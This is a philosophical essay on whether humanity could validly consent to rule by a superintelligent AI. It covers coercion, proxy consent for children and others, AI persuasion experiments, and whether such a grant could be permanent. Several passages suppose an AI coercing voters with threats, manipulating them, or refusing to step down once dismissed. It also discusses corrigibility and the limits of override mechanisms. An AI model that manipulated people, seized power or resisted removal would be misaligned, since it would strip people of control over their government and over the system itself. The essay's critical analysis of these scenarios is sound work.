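The wording of a proposal does not show whether it is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company. Philosophers tell the two apart by comparing the outcome of refusing with a baseline. Someone who refuses the robber ends up worse off than if the robber had never appeared, whereas a patient who refuses the drug is only as ill as she already was.

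People's expectations are an unreliable baseline for telling threats from offers. Nozick imagines a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to spare him that day's beating if he does a certain task. The proposal is better than what the slave expects, but it is still a threat because the owner has no right to beat him.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) holds that a proposal coerces someone if the proposer indicates that he will make her worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, usually by violating her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to spoil her picnic would meet only the first condition, because she could reasonably refuse.

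Whether it is reasonable to reject the charter depends partly on how much doing so would raise the risk of extinction. If the risk rose by ten percentage points, the expected loss would be 830 million lives, and few people would think it reasonable to accept that loss for self-government. If it rose by one in a million, the expected loss would be about 8,300 lives, and a person could reasonably refuse. So a campaign that exaggerated the danger could persuade people that they couldn't reasonably refuse when they could.

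Other philosophers think that a lack of acceptable options is enough to make a choice involuntary. Olsaretti argues in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that people are not responsible for the costs of a choice they made because they had no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard of well-being. It does not matter who took the alternatives away, or whether anybody did, but their absence must be the reason for the choice. If Ana would want the ruler even in a safe world, she chooses voluntarily however dangerous the world is, like Locke's man who is happy to stay in the locked room.

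If this view applied to all consent, a patient with a ruptured appendix could not validly agree to surgery, which is hard to accept. But Olsaretti is describing when people must bear the consequences of their choices, and that suggests a more moderate position. The patient's agreement could permit the surgeon to operate even if it would be unfair to hold her to every charge in the small print. Similarly, frightened voters might permit a ruler to protect them without taking on a lasting duty to obey it, though the charter would have them agree to both.

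### Who made the danger

Suppose a voter says yes only because she reasonably fears a disaster. Under Wertheimer's test, whether her consent is valid depends on the source of the danger, but the source doesn't matter under the view that a lack of acceptable options invalidates consent.

| Source of the danger | Wertheimer's test | Lack of acceptable options |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler itself | Invalid | Invalid |
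| The company that built it | Invalid if the company owes people protection | Invalid |
| A rival's AI | Valid unless the ruler withholds help it owes | Invalid |
| A natural disaster | Valid unless the ruler withholds help it owes | Invalid |

If the system announced that it would cut off the world's electricity unless the charter passed, it would be coercing voters as a robber coerces a victim. The philosopher Stephen White argues that a threat unfairly makes its victim responsible for what the coercer does. Here, the people who voted no would seem responsible for a blackout the system caused.

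A benevolent system would not make this threat, but voters do not know that it is benevolent. Some might vote yes because they thought it could seize power anyway and did not want to provoke it, much as people may when an occupying army is watching them vote. Under Wertheimer's test, these voters are not coerced if the system has proposed nothing, yet they are hardly free. The system could promise to accept a no vote, but this would reassure only people who could hold it to the promise.

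The company that built the system might never threaten anyone either. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly compared European states to protection rackets. He wrote that a racketeer produces "both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it", while a legitimate protector has little control over whether the danger appears. Many rulers were closer to racketeers because they taxed their subjects for protection against wars that the rulers themselves had provoked. Tilly was explaining how states grew, not proposing a test of consent, but his definition of a racketeer would fit a company that created a dangerous technology and then offered the public one of its own systems as a ruler.

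The company's proposal can be coercive even if, as the company could argue, the danger now exists whatever voters decide. Suppose an arsonist sets fire to a house, regrets it, and offers to put the fire out in exchange for the deeds. He isn't threatening to light another fire, but the owner is entitled to have him put this one out for nothing. If he walks away when she refuses, he leaves her worse off than she ought to be, so his proposal coerces her. Whether an AI company is in his position depends on how it behaved. A company that recklessly released a dangerous system owes people protection from it, while one that took every reasonable precaution may owe them less.

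The company might add that its competitors would have built the same thing. The danger would then be expected, but the slave's beating was expected too, and if the excuse worked for one company it would work for all of them. The excuse would be weaker still if the company had blocked other ways to avoid the danger. The philosopher David Zimmerman describes a destitute islander whose only prospective employer offers him a pittance, and calls the offer coercive if the employer has kept him there by preventing anyone from building boats. A company that had lobbied against a treaty to control the danger would be in a similar position to that employer.

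People might vote to be ruled by an AI system because another country's AI threatens them, even though the system on the ballot had nothing to do with the threat. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, discusses Goodguy, who hires a bodyguard because Badguy has threatened him. Enoch takes this agreement to be valid, so Goodguy owes the bodyguard his fee. If Goodguy had instead promised to pay Badguy to go away, he would owe him nothing. On Enoch's account, the two cases differ because Goodguy already had a right to be left alone by Badguy, but no right to a free bodyguard.

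Philosophers disagree about such cases. Millum (2014), in *Consent Under Pressure*, argues that an illegitimate threat that controls someone's decision invalidates her consent, whoever makes the threat. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, defend the view that the consent is partially valid. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, thinks it is valid if the person's options include everything that the person receiving her consent has a duty to offer, and no autonomy-reducing option that the recipient has a duty not to offer.

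Gerver's condition is the most useful for judging the charter. A strong swimmer who finds a child drowning has a duty to pull her out, and may not demand her inheritance in return. If the system could defeat the hostile AI without ruling anyone, it would probably have a similar duty to do so, and a ballot that offered only rule or destruction would leave out an option that voters were owed. If the system could not win without final authority, the ballot would leave out nothing that voters were owed, and the yes votes might count as consent.

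On the common view, a voter who fears an asteroid can validly consent, like the patient with the ruptured appendix, because nobody is wronging the voter. But a system that could deflect the asteroid might demand to govern the planet in return. On Wertheimer's test, that would be coercive only if people were entitled to the rescue. Joan McGregor focuses instead on bargaining power. On her theory, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on the stronger, the stronger can influence whether some serious evil happens to the weaker, and the stronger takes advantage of this. Others would say that the system was exploiting people, which makes the terms unfair without making the agreement void.

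### Bargains struck in distress

Courts have long dealt with unfair terms agreed in an emergency, because a ship in trouble often has only one possible rescuer. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), two ships were sheltering at Holyhead in Wales when one began dragging her anchors towards the other. A tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the captain agreed. An English judge set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200.

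*Post v. Jones* (1857) concerned the *Richmond*, an American whaling ship that ran aground near the Bering Strait. The captains of three other whaling ships held an auction on the spot and bought the *Richmond*'s oil for a dollar a barrel or less. The US Supreme Court refused to treat this as a sale, because there had been "no market, no money, no competition". It treated the buyers as rescuers, entitled to reasonable pay.

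Courts have sometimes enforced bargains made in distress. In *The Elfrida* (1898), the US Supreme Court upheld a contract to pay $22,000 for freeing a steamship stranded off Texas, although the job had turned out to be easier than expected. The captain had been able to consult the ship's owners before he agreed. Courts want to keep rescue worthwhile, since tugs would stay in harbour if no bargain made in danger could be enforced, but they also don't want a tug's master to be able to demand the whole ship as payment.

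A similar rule for the charter would uphold the voters' agreement to be protected but limit the ruler's terms to what protection required. If the threat were a hostile AI, the system might control data centres and communications networks, but not schools, marriage or the criminal courts. Its powers would end on a fixed date, and a human court would later review how it had used them and order compensation for abuses.

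The minimum powers might be large. Hobbes writes that whoever transfers a right "transferreth the Means of enjoying it", so people who grant a right to govern also grant the right to raise money for soldiers. The system could argue that it must control schools and churches to protect people, because a hostile AI might hide in a school's computers or recruit helpers through a church. Voters would have trouble judging whether this was true.

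Review would also be harder than in the tug's case, where the judge could reduce a payment of £1,000 to £200. No court could give people back ten years in which they had no say over their laws. The rule could work only for a grant of less power than the charter gives, because a ruler with final authority cannot be subject to review by a court.

Tug owners expect to be paid for risking their boats and crews, and courts allow for that, but a benevolent superintelligence would need no reward. It would protect people on narrow terms if those were enough. If it insisted on final authority anyway, voters would have good reason to doubt its benevolence.

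### How well AI persuades

A warning differs from a threat because the person who gives it does not control the danger. If the system warned of a hostile AI that did not exist, it would be deceiving voters rather than coercing them, and their consent would fail because they were misinformed. But even an honest system might be so persuasive that a yes vote showed little about the voter's own judgement.

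Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive current systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

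The strongest human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win a £1,000 prize. The AI beat them, and they later returned after practising against it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
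|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

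Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable facts it gave per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The accuracy of claims mattered much less than their number. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were wrong.

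These results do not show that an AI could win a referendum. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and people might be harder to persuade about who should rule them. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This fading would be less of a safeguard in the world vote than in ordinary politics, because persuasion would only have to last until polling day, and the ruler would already be in place if voters later changed their minds.

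### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion does not in itself invalidate consent. A patient who agrees to a knee replacement because her surgeon gave her good reasons has consented validly. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) uses the example of a guest who admires an ornament and accepts it as a gift. He would be wrong to take it if he had threatened the host. If instead he knew it was valuable and spent months convincing the host that it was an ugly fake, the host would hand it over gladly, but only because the guest had manipulated him.

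The philosopher Robert Noggle suggested in 1996 that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that he himself regards as inappropriate. On this view, a campaigner who frightens people with accurate evidence of a danger he thinks is grave is persuading them, but he is manipulating them if he tries to make them more frightened than he thinks the facts justify. Two campaigners could therefore give the same speech and only one of them be manipulative. To judge the system's campaign by this standard, voters would have to know what the system really believed.

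True statements can manipulate people too. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, the listener is responding to reasons. In the third, she is responding to the number of claims instead, and a campaigner who piled up true claims for that effect would be manipulating her.

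Human candidates run their own campaigns, and nobody thinks this makes elections invalid. But they usually face opponents of roughly similar ability, and voters can later remove the winner. The charter's opponents might need another superintelligence to answer the candidate, and the candidate's builder might be the only company that had one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could skew such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

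Governments could ban the system from campaigning, but it would still have a duty to tell voters what it knew about the charter's risks. A better rule might let it publish one statement, identical for every voter, and answer questions in public, where opponents could check and rebut its claims. The rule would also bar it from discussing the charter with voters privately. The experiments suggest that limiting the length and speed of its answers would remove most of the persuasive advantage current systems have. Even within those limits, a superintelligence might still choose its words far better than any debater could.

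Campaign rules would do little about the system's influence in the years before the vote, when it might have been people's doctor, tutor and confidant. Good advice over ten years is a legitimate reason to trust an adviser. But the same conversations could have changed what people hoped for and feared, even if the system had never mentioned the charter. Finding out how far it had shaped their preferences would take records of those conversations and an independent person who could interpret them.

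## Children and others who cannot consent for themselves

Fair campaign rules do not help people who cannot vote, including the 2.4 billion children the world vote leaves out and some adults who could not take part even if given a ballot. The World Health Organization estimates that 57 million people had dementia in 2021, though many of them could still answer a simple question. About one person in a hundred has an intellectual disability, usually a mild one. Nobody has counted the adults who could not understand even the basic idea of a system having the final say, but these figures suggest there are tens of millions, or roughly 1% of adults. The number will probably grow as people live longer. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *Give Parents the Vote*, cite projections that as many as 15 million Americans, nearly 4% of the population, may have dementia by 2050.

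People consent every day on behalf of others who cannot, a practice called proxy consent. Parents agree to their children's vaccinations, and a daughter may agree to surgery for a father who no longer recognizes her. The charter's supporters could ask parents and guardians to accept the ruler on behalf of those in their care.

### How a proxy decides

Suppose Ana's father has advanced dementia and catches pneumonia. American doctors and courts generally apply three standards in order, each relying less on the patient's own wishes than the one before. First, they follow his known wishes, such as a signed document refusing a ventilator. If he left no instructions, his proxy uses substituted judgment, which means choosing what he would have chosen. Ana might remember that he hated hospitals and was angry when his brother spent a month on machines. If nobody knows enough about him to judge what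 he would have chosen, the proxy goes by his best interests and weighs the pain of treatment against the time and comfort he would gain.

English law has a single test, best interests, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. But whoever decides must consider the patient's past and present wishes, and doctors must obey a valid advance refusal of treatment, so the results are often similar.

Hardly anyone has left instructions about rule by a superintelligence, though someone with early dementia could write some before the vote. Substituted judgment, which means choosing as the person would have chosen, might work for many adults who have lost the ability to decide. If Ana's father was a union organizer for forty years and never let anyone else touch his ballot paper, she has good reason to think he would refuse the charter, even though she accepts it.

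Courts have disagreed about whether substituted judgment makes sense for someone who was never able to make their own decisions. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts applied it to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability and leukaemia, and allowed doctors to withhold chemotherapy that he would not have understood. New York's highest court rejected the approach in 1981 in the case of John Storar, a 52-year-old with a similar disability and bladder cancer. It quoted a witness who compared asking what Storar would want to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" A baby likewise has no opinions about government that could reveal what she would choose, so her proxy can only go by her interests.

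### What parents cannot decide for a grown child

Locke gives parents authority over their children until the "age of discretion". In sections 116 to 118 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says that a father must keep his own promises but "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity", because a grown son is as free as his father was. For example, he says a son born in France to English parents is a subject of neither king at birth and may choose which government to join when he grows up.

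On this view, parents' votes for the ruler could not bind their children past the age of eighteen, or people not yet born. About 130 million people turn eighteen every year, and the ruler would need the consent of each of them. Locke also explains why states never seem to need this consent. Young people give it one at a time as they come of age, "and not in a multitude together", so people don't notice it and conclude that they are subjects by nature.

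Locke does allow fathers one indirect power. A father can require a son who wants to inherit his land to join his father's commonwealth. The son could refuse the land and go elsewhere, but the charter would attach this condition to all the land on earth.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights they cannot use yet, which other people must save for the adults they will become. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a paper on his theory, describes these "rights-in-trust" as autonomy rights held in escrow until adulthood. Someone who cut off a baby's legs would violate her right to walk before she was old enough to use it. The trustee protects these rights from both the child's own choices and her parents. A judge settling a dispute about a child's upbringing should therefore try to send her into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

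A share in government seems to be one of the rights that adults hold in trust for children. Supporters of rule by a superintelligence could answer that it would give children far more opportunities than it took away, since it might save many who would otherwise die young of diseases like malaria. If keeping a child's future open only means giving her as many options as possible, they may be right. But a trustee has duties beyond increasing the fund. If he doubles a girl's inheritance but arranges for a bank to control it for the rest of her life, he has made her richer but given away her right to control her own money as an adult.

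Some philosophers doubt that children have any such special right. In *No right to an open future*, Millum finds no compelling argument for it and thinks the sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other rights that nobody disputes. This weakens the case against the charter, because an interest in having a say as an adult can be outweighed by other interests, such as surviving childhood. But it doesn't strengthen the parents' position. According to *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), parents' rights depend on the child's best interest, so parents have significantly fewer rights over their children than most people think.

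### Why an operation is different

Parents make choices that last a lifetime. A mother may agree to the amputation of her son's crushed leg, and he will live without it for seventy years. But the surgeon gains no power over him beyond that operation. Judges also supervise parents. Fishkin (2025) notes in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote* that the law can take the decision away from parents who refuse lifesaving treatment on religious grounds. In many US states, parents cannot even settle a child's injury claim without a judge's approval. The mother's authority also ends when her son turns eighteen and makes his own medical decisions.

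The charter covers everyone under the ruler's authority, including children, and still binds them as adults. The ruler would also have authority over any judge who might later ask whether their parents had chosen well.

When an unconscious patient will probably wake tomorrow, doctors stop his bleeding tonight but wait to ask him about a hip replacement. Most of the world's children will be able to decide for themselves within eighteen years. A parent who believes that her child needs the ruler's protection now therefore has a reason to accept a temporary guardian, which is much less than the charter requires.

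### Supporting people instead of replacing them

Disability law has moved away from having proxies decide for disabled people. Article 12 of the *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, a UN treaty adopted in 2006, recognizes that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the standing to hold and exercise rights, for example by signing a lease or voting. The article obliges governments to give disabled people any support they may need to exercise it.

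The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, reads the article strictly in its *General comment No. 1* (2014). It distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions, and says a lack of that skill never justifies taking away the legal power to decide. Governments must abolish guardianship, not just offer support with decisions alongside it. A supporter might explain a contract in plain words or interpret the gestures of someone who does not speak. The person can refuse the support or end it at any time, and outsiders must be able to challenge a supporter who ignores her wishes. If significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, others must act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than her best interests. For disabled children, best interests remain a primary consideration,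 and their own views gain weight as they mature.

On this approach, nobody would lose a vote in a referendum because of a disability, and no guardian would cast one for an adult.

The strongest objection concerns people whose wishes nobody can discover. For a man in a permanent coma who left no instructions, or for John Storar, a "best interpretation" is someone else's decision. Wishes can also conflict. A woman in a manic episode may insist on giving away her savings a month after begging her family to stop her if she tried. The Committee's answer is advance planning, in which she decides beforehand when her instructions take effect, but that helps only if she planned. When Australia ratified the treaty, it declared that Article 12 permits substitute decisions as a last resort, subject to safeguards. Canada declared that the article permits them in appropriate circumstances and in accordance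 with the law, and reserved the right to keep using them with safeguards. The Committee's comments do not legally bind governments. In 2025 the Committee expressed concern at the large number of disabled people still under guardianship in Finland (findings reproduced in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

The charter itself could count as guardianship under the Committee's definition. The Committee's 2018 correction to *General comment No. 1* counts a system as substitute decision-making if it has any one of three features: it removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; it lets someone else appoint the decision-maker, possibly against her will; or it decides by her objective best interests rather than her own preferences. The original text had joined the three with "and". The charter could have all three. Ben would lose his legal power to take part in lawmaking,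 other voters would have appointed the ruler over his objection, and a benevolent ruler with unlimited powers could decide anything according to what was good for him. Ordinary governments also make rules that people dislike, but they do not usually claim final authority over a competent adult's private affairs.

### If the machine could ask them

Some people who seem unable to consent only lack a way to answer. In a study published in 2010, doctors in Britain and Belgium put 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness into brain scanners and asked them to imagine playing tennis or walking through familiar places. Five produced brain activity that matched the task, and one used it to answer yes-or-no questions. A superintelligence could presumably communicate with such patients far better. It might also learn what one woman means by her blinks, or find the hour of the day when a man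 with dementia thinks most clearly.

Kleinfeld and Sachs write that if doctors could restore a comatose citizen to competence for a few hours on election day, the government would have no reason to stop him from voting, and that the same would be true of a pill that briefly gave children an adult's maturity. Such a pill would let a child decide for herself whether to consent, but by changing who she is. A four-year-old with the judgement of a forty-year-old might give a different answer from the one she will give at forty.

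Without such a pill, help with expression would reduce the number of adults who need proxies, perhaps greatly, but it would do little for young children. A toddler can make clear what she wants for breakfast, but she has no wish about who should govern, and a helper that got her to express one would have created it.

The helper would also need to have no stake in the answer. The Committee treats deception and manipulation by a supporter as signs of undue influence, and courts distrust a will if the main heir helped to write it. If the system that would rule also interpreted for a silent patient, it could report that he had agreed to its rule, and his family might have no way to check. A different system could interpret for him while people who know him watched. It would need to find out what he is saying now rather than predict what he would say.

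### Citizenship and best interests

A supporter might argue that parents already accept a government on their children's behalf. Ana's daughter became a citizen without anyone asking her, and nobody thinks Ana wronged her. By the same reasoning, Ana could accept the charter for her too.

Many countries confer citizenship at birth whether or not the parents want it, so in most cases parents have not consented to it on their child's behalf. A better comparison is with immigrants who include their children when they apply for naturalization. But those children gain a future share in power. Kleinfeld and Sachs write that a democratic government exercises power over its people, and "the people equally exercise power over it". A naturalized child will be able to vote at eighteen, and she may emigrate or, in most countries, renounce her citizenship. Under the charter she would have the duties of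 citizenship without the vote.

Another argument starts from the best-interests standard, which requires proxies for young children to do what is best for them. The ruler is assumed to be benevolent and competent, so a proxy ought to accept its rule. If she refuses, a court should overrule her, as it would overrule a parent who refused a child's transfusion. Consent then seems to make no difference, because the proxy may not refuse.

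Nobody's authority over a newborn rests on her consent, including her mother's. But a proxy deciding what is best for her must still compare rule by a superintelligence with the alternatives, including a superintelligence that cures her illnesses and advises her government without ruling it. The proxy also has to act on the available evidence. A court can overrule a parent who refuses a transfusion because doctors have given millions of them, whereas nobody has ever lived under rule by a superintelligence.

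The argument also applies only to people who cannot decide for themselves. A baby's best interests determine her treatment only because she cannot decide. If the same standard applied to Ben, doctors could operate on him whenever it would do him good, even if he refused. Even for the baby, the argument would justify the ruler's authority only until she could decide for herself.

It is also unclear who decides what a child's best interests are. Kleinfeld and Sachs say parents define them, as they do when they choose a child's religion. If so, Ben's children have an interest in refusing the charter and Ana's daughter has an interest in accepting it. If best interests are instead objective, the same answer applies to all 2.4 billion children, and there is no need to ask any parent.

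### Votes cast by parents

Kleinfeld and Sachs propose that parents should vote on their children's behalf. They call this parent proxy voting, and others call it Demeny voting after the demographer Paul Demeny. Each child would have one vote. A single mother with one child would cast two votes, and a couple with one child would cast one and a half each, so parents who disagreed would cancel out each other's extra half vote. Court-appointed guardians could vote in the same way for adults who cannot vote for themselves, but institutions such as nursing homes could not. Politicians have proposed versions of the idea in Germany and Hungary.

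If this rule had applied in the world vote, and parents had cast their children's votes in the same proportions as their own, the yes votes would have risen from 3.3 billion to about 4.6 billion, or from 40% to 56% of everyone alive. The charter's supporters could then have claimed a majority of humanity, although no child had agreed to the charter.

Fishkin's main objection is that parents' other powers, such as consenting to a vaccination, concern only their own child, whereas votes combine to bind a whole community. He argues that all voters, parents or not, should have an equal say and should vote for what is best for the community, including its children. His point applies strongly to the charter, since the half vote Ana casts for her daughter would help impose the ruler on Ben's children.

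Stephanopoulos (2025) doubts that parents would represent their children accurately. Parents' political preferences tend to differ considerably from their children's, and in the United States parents lean more Republican, so he thinks proxy votes would correct only part of the present imbalance. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *What Is Voting For?*, reply that parents very often define their children's interests, even when parent and child disagree. They add that children's interests are currently left to strangers rather than ignored, because the median voter decides for them.

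Fishkin would instead lower the voting age to fourteen, citing evidence that high school students are as able to vote as young adults. In the world vote, this would let roughly half a billion more people give or refuse their own consent, but about 1.9 billion younger children would still have no vote.

The case for letting parents vote for their children is strongest in ordinary elections, which recur every few years and affect interests that parents know better than strangers do. A sixteen-year-old whose mother votes against her wishes can vote the other way at the next election. Kleinfeld and Sachs rely on this in defending a fixed voting age, writing that children who disagree with their parents are "only being asked to wait". Under the charter, the sixteen-year-old would have nothing to vote on when she turned eighteen.

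## How long a grant of authority lasts

The sixteen-year-old would have nothing to vote on because the charter has no end date. It grants the ruler final authority once, and no human body can revoke that grant. Even if every adult alive had agreed, it is doubtful whether a people can permanently give up governing itself.

### Lending power or surrendering it

Hobbes thought a grant of authority could last indefinitely. In *Leviathan*, the people who set up a sovereign make an agreement with one another, and the sovereign is not a party to it. He therefore cannot break it, and they cannot release themselves without his permission. Their duty to obey him ends only when he can no longer protect them. A superintelligent ruler might never lose that ability, so on Hobbes's theory its subjects might have to obey it forever.

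Locke thought of government as a trust. A trustee looks after property for somebody else's benefit and can lose the position by abusing it. Locke argued that the people likewise keep the power to remove lawmakers who betray their purpose, and to judge whether this has happened. But he did not let them dismiss a government merely because they had changed their minds. At the end of the *Second Treatise* he says that power returns to society when rulers forfeit it by misconduct, or when a term that society set in advance runs out. The charter sets no term, and a benevolent and competent ruler would not commit the misconduct. People who accept Locke's theory and want a way out would have to write one into the charter before the vote.

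Medieval lawyers disagreed about a similar grant. The Roman jurist Ulpian had written that the emperor's will has the force of law because the Roman people conferred all their power on him by a statute called the *lex regia*. Irnerius, who taught law at Bologna around 1100, held that the people had transferred this power and could no longer make laws. Azo, who taught there a century later, thought they had granted it without giving it up, and pointed out that the Romans had granted their power before and taken it back. By their time the grant was more than a thousand years old, the emperors were German, and neither lawyer had the text of the statute to consult.

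### Selling oneself into slavery

Selling oneself into slavery would be the clearest case of binding oneself for ever. Philosophers have given several reasons why a person can't do this, and the reasons rule out different kinds of charter.

Locke argues in section 23 of the *Second Treatise* that nobody can give away more power than he has. A man has no right to destroy himself, since his life belongs to God, so he cannot give anyone else the power to kill him at will. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, notes that Simmons reads Locke as denying that even express consent can authorize a tyrant. This argument limits how much power a ruler can be given but has little bearing on how long he can keep it. A permanent charter that protected people's lives and basic rights might satisfy Locke, while one without those protections would fail even if it lasted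 a week. People who don't believe that life belongs to God would also need another reason to accept the limit.

Rousseau says in the fourth chapter of *On the Social Contract* that an agreement giving one side absolute authority and the other unlimited obedience is empty, because the master owes the slave nothing. He adds that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. An arbitrary government would be legitimate only if each generation were free to accept or reject it, and he says it would then no longer be arbitrary.

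In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that we should normally let a person live as he chooses out of respect for his freedom. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up that freedom permanently, so respect for it gives us no reason to uphold the sale. The difficulty is that people often close off options for good, for example by having a child. Supporters of the charter could say that its subjects would still choose their jobs and spouses, and would lose only one vote in 5.9 billion. However, those private choices would last only as long as the ruler kept the laws that protect them, which brings the subjects closer to Mill's slave.

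Nozick disagreed with all of them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he wrote that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. If he is right, Ana may accept the ruler for the rest of her life. But she can give up only her own freedom, so his view does not help the charter's supporters justify the ruler's authority over Ben or Ana's daughter.

| | Permanent, unlimited powers | Permanent, with protected rights | Unlimited powers, renewed by regular votes |
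|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Invalid | Possibly valid | Invalid |
| Rousseau | Invalid | Invalid, since a people cannot transfer lawmaking | Invalid for the same reason |
| Mill | Invalid | Probably invalid | Possibly valid |
| Nozick | Valid for those who agree | Valid for those who agree | Valid for those who agree |

### The right to dismiss a ruler and the ability to do it

Supporters could meet Mill's objection by adding a clause that lets people dismiss the ruler by majority vote. That would give people a legal right to withdraw, but they would also need the power to enforce it. A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive because other people carry out the decision. The bank stops accepting his signature, the guards take his pass, and a court backs the directors if he refuses to go. If he controlled the bank, the guards and the court, the directors would have the same legal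 right but could only hope that he left.

Rost writes that a formal override of a superintelligence is insufficient if people lack the practical capacity to use it. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or shut it down. A corrigible superintelligence would accept limits that it could overcome. Engineers might instead design limits that a system could not escape however intelligent it was, but nobody has shown how to do this for a superintelligence. A system too weak to escape its limits would hardly count as a superintelligence. Otherwise, people's control lasts only while the system is willing to accept it. Its builders may have made it willing, or, as Rost suggests, it may decide for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern.

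A benevolent ruler might be unwilling to leave. Suppose it is preventing ten million deaths a year and knows that human governments would fail to prevent them. If it cared only about people's welfare, it would have a strong reason to stay after people voted to remove it. Voters would need a ruler that leaves when they tell it to, even if it is certain they are making a terrible mistake.

The ruler's willingness to leave when dismissed also has to last. If there were a 2% chance in each decade that it disappeared, perhaps after a faulty update, the right to dismiss the ruler would have an 82% chance of still working after a century and a 36% chance after five centuries.

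In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months, to preserve the constitution and not to change it. The arrangement relied on the dictator's willingness to give up power. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, who in 458 BC dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. Four centuries later Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and a group of senators stabbed him to death, a remedy that works only against a ruler who is as vulnerable as everybody else.

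Even if the ruler left willingly, people might not be able to govern without it, like the health ministry whose staff could no longer do the calculations. To keep a real choice, some people would have to go on governing while the ruler was in office. They might run a few courts, hospitals and power grids without its help, though probably less well than it would.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Later generations would not have agreed to the charter. The English Parliament of 1689 submitted itself, its heirs and its posterity to the new king and queen "for ever". Thomas Paine objected in *Rights of Man* (1791) that "every age and generation must be as free to act for itself" as those before it. He thought old laws stayed in force because people who could repeal them and had not done so had consented to them.

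Thomas Jefferson thought that the power of repeal was not enough. His *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written from Paris in September 1789 while the French were drafting a constitution, begins from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. A man may use his land while he lives but cannot burden it with debts that his successors are bound by nature to pay. Since a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, a whole generation cannot do so either. Jefferson concluded that one generation is to another "as one independant nation to another".

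He then worked out how long a generation lasts.

1. He took a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a society in which that number were born every year and died at those ages. It would always contain 617,703 people.
2. In this society 10,675 people would turn 21 every year, and 348,417 people would be over 21 at any time.
3. He calculated that half of the people over 21 on a given day would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

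The result is easy to check roughly. Because the number of adults never changes, 10,675 adults must die each year, as many as come of age. If everyone who died had been an adult at the start, half of the original 348,417 would be dead in a little over 16 years. Some of the dead came of age later, so it takes somewhat longer.

Jefferson argued that a law expires after 19 years, because by then most of the adults whose will made it are dead. If anyone enforces it longer, "it is an act of force and not of right". He anticipated Paine's view that people can always repeal a law they dislike, and replied that in practice they often can't, because they cannot all assemble, they are unequally represented, and factions and bribery get in the way. He thought a law that expires is easier to control than one that somebody has to repeal.

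Agmon gives an example of why the power of repeal would not be enough even if it worked perfectly. If a foreign country announced that its laws now applied to the United States, but that Americans could repeal any of them by majority vote, Americans would still say that those laws had no authority over them. By the same reasoning, a clause that let people dismiss the ruler would not give the ruler authority over a generation that had never appointed it.

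### Madison's reply and Otsuka's

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison called the idea that a government's authority should expire unless renewed "a great one" but thought it impractical. He argued that a government that people often revised would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each deadline would encourage factions. If people failed to agree on a renewal in time, there would be no government at all. Because property depends on law, nobody could be sure of keeping what they owned as the expiry date approached.

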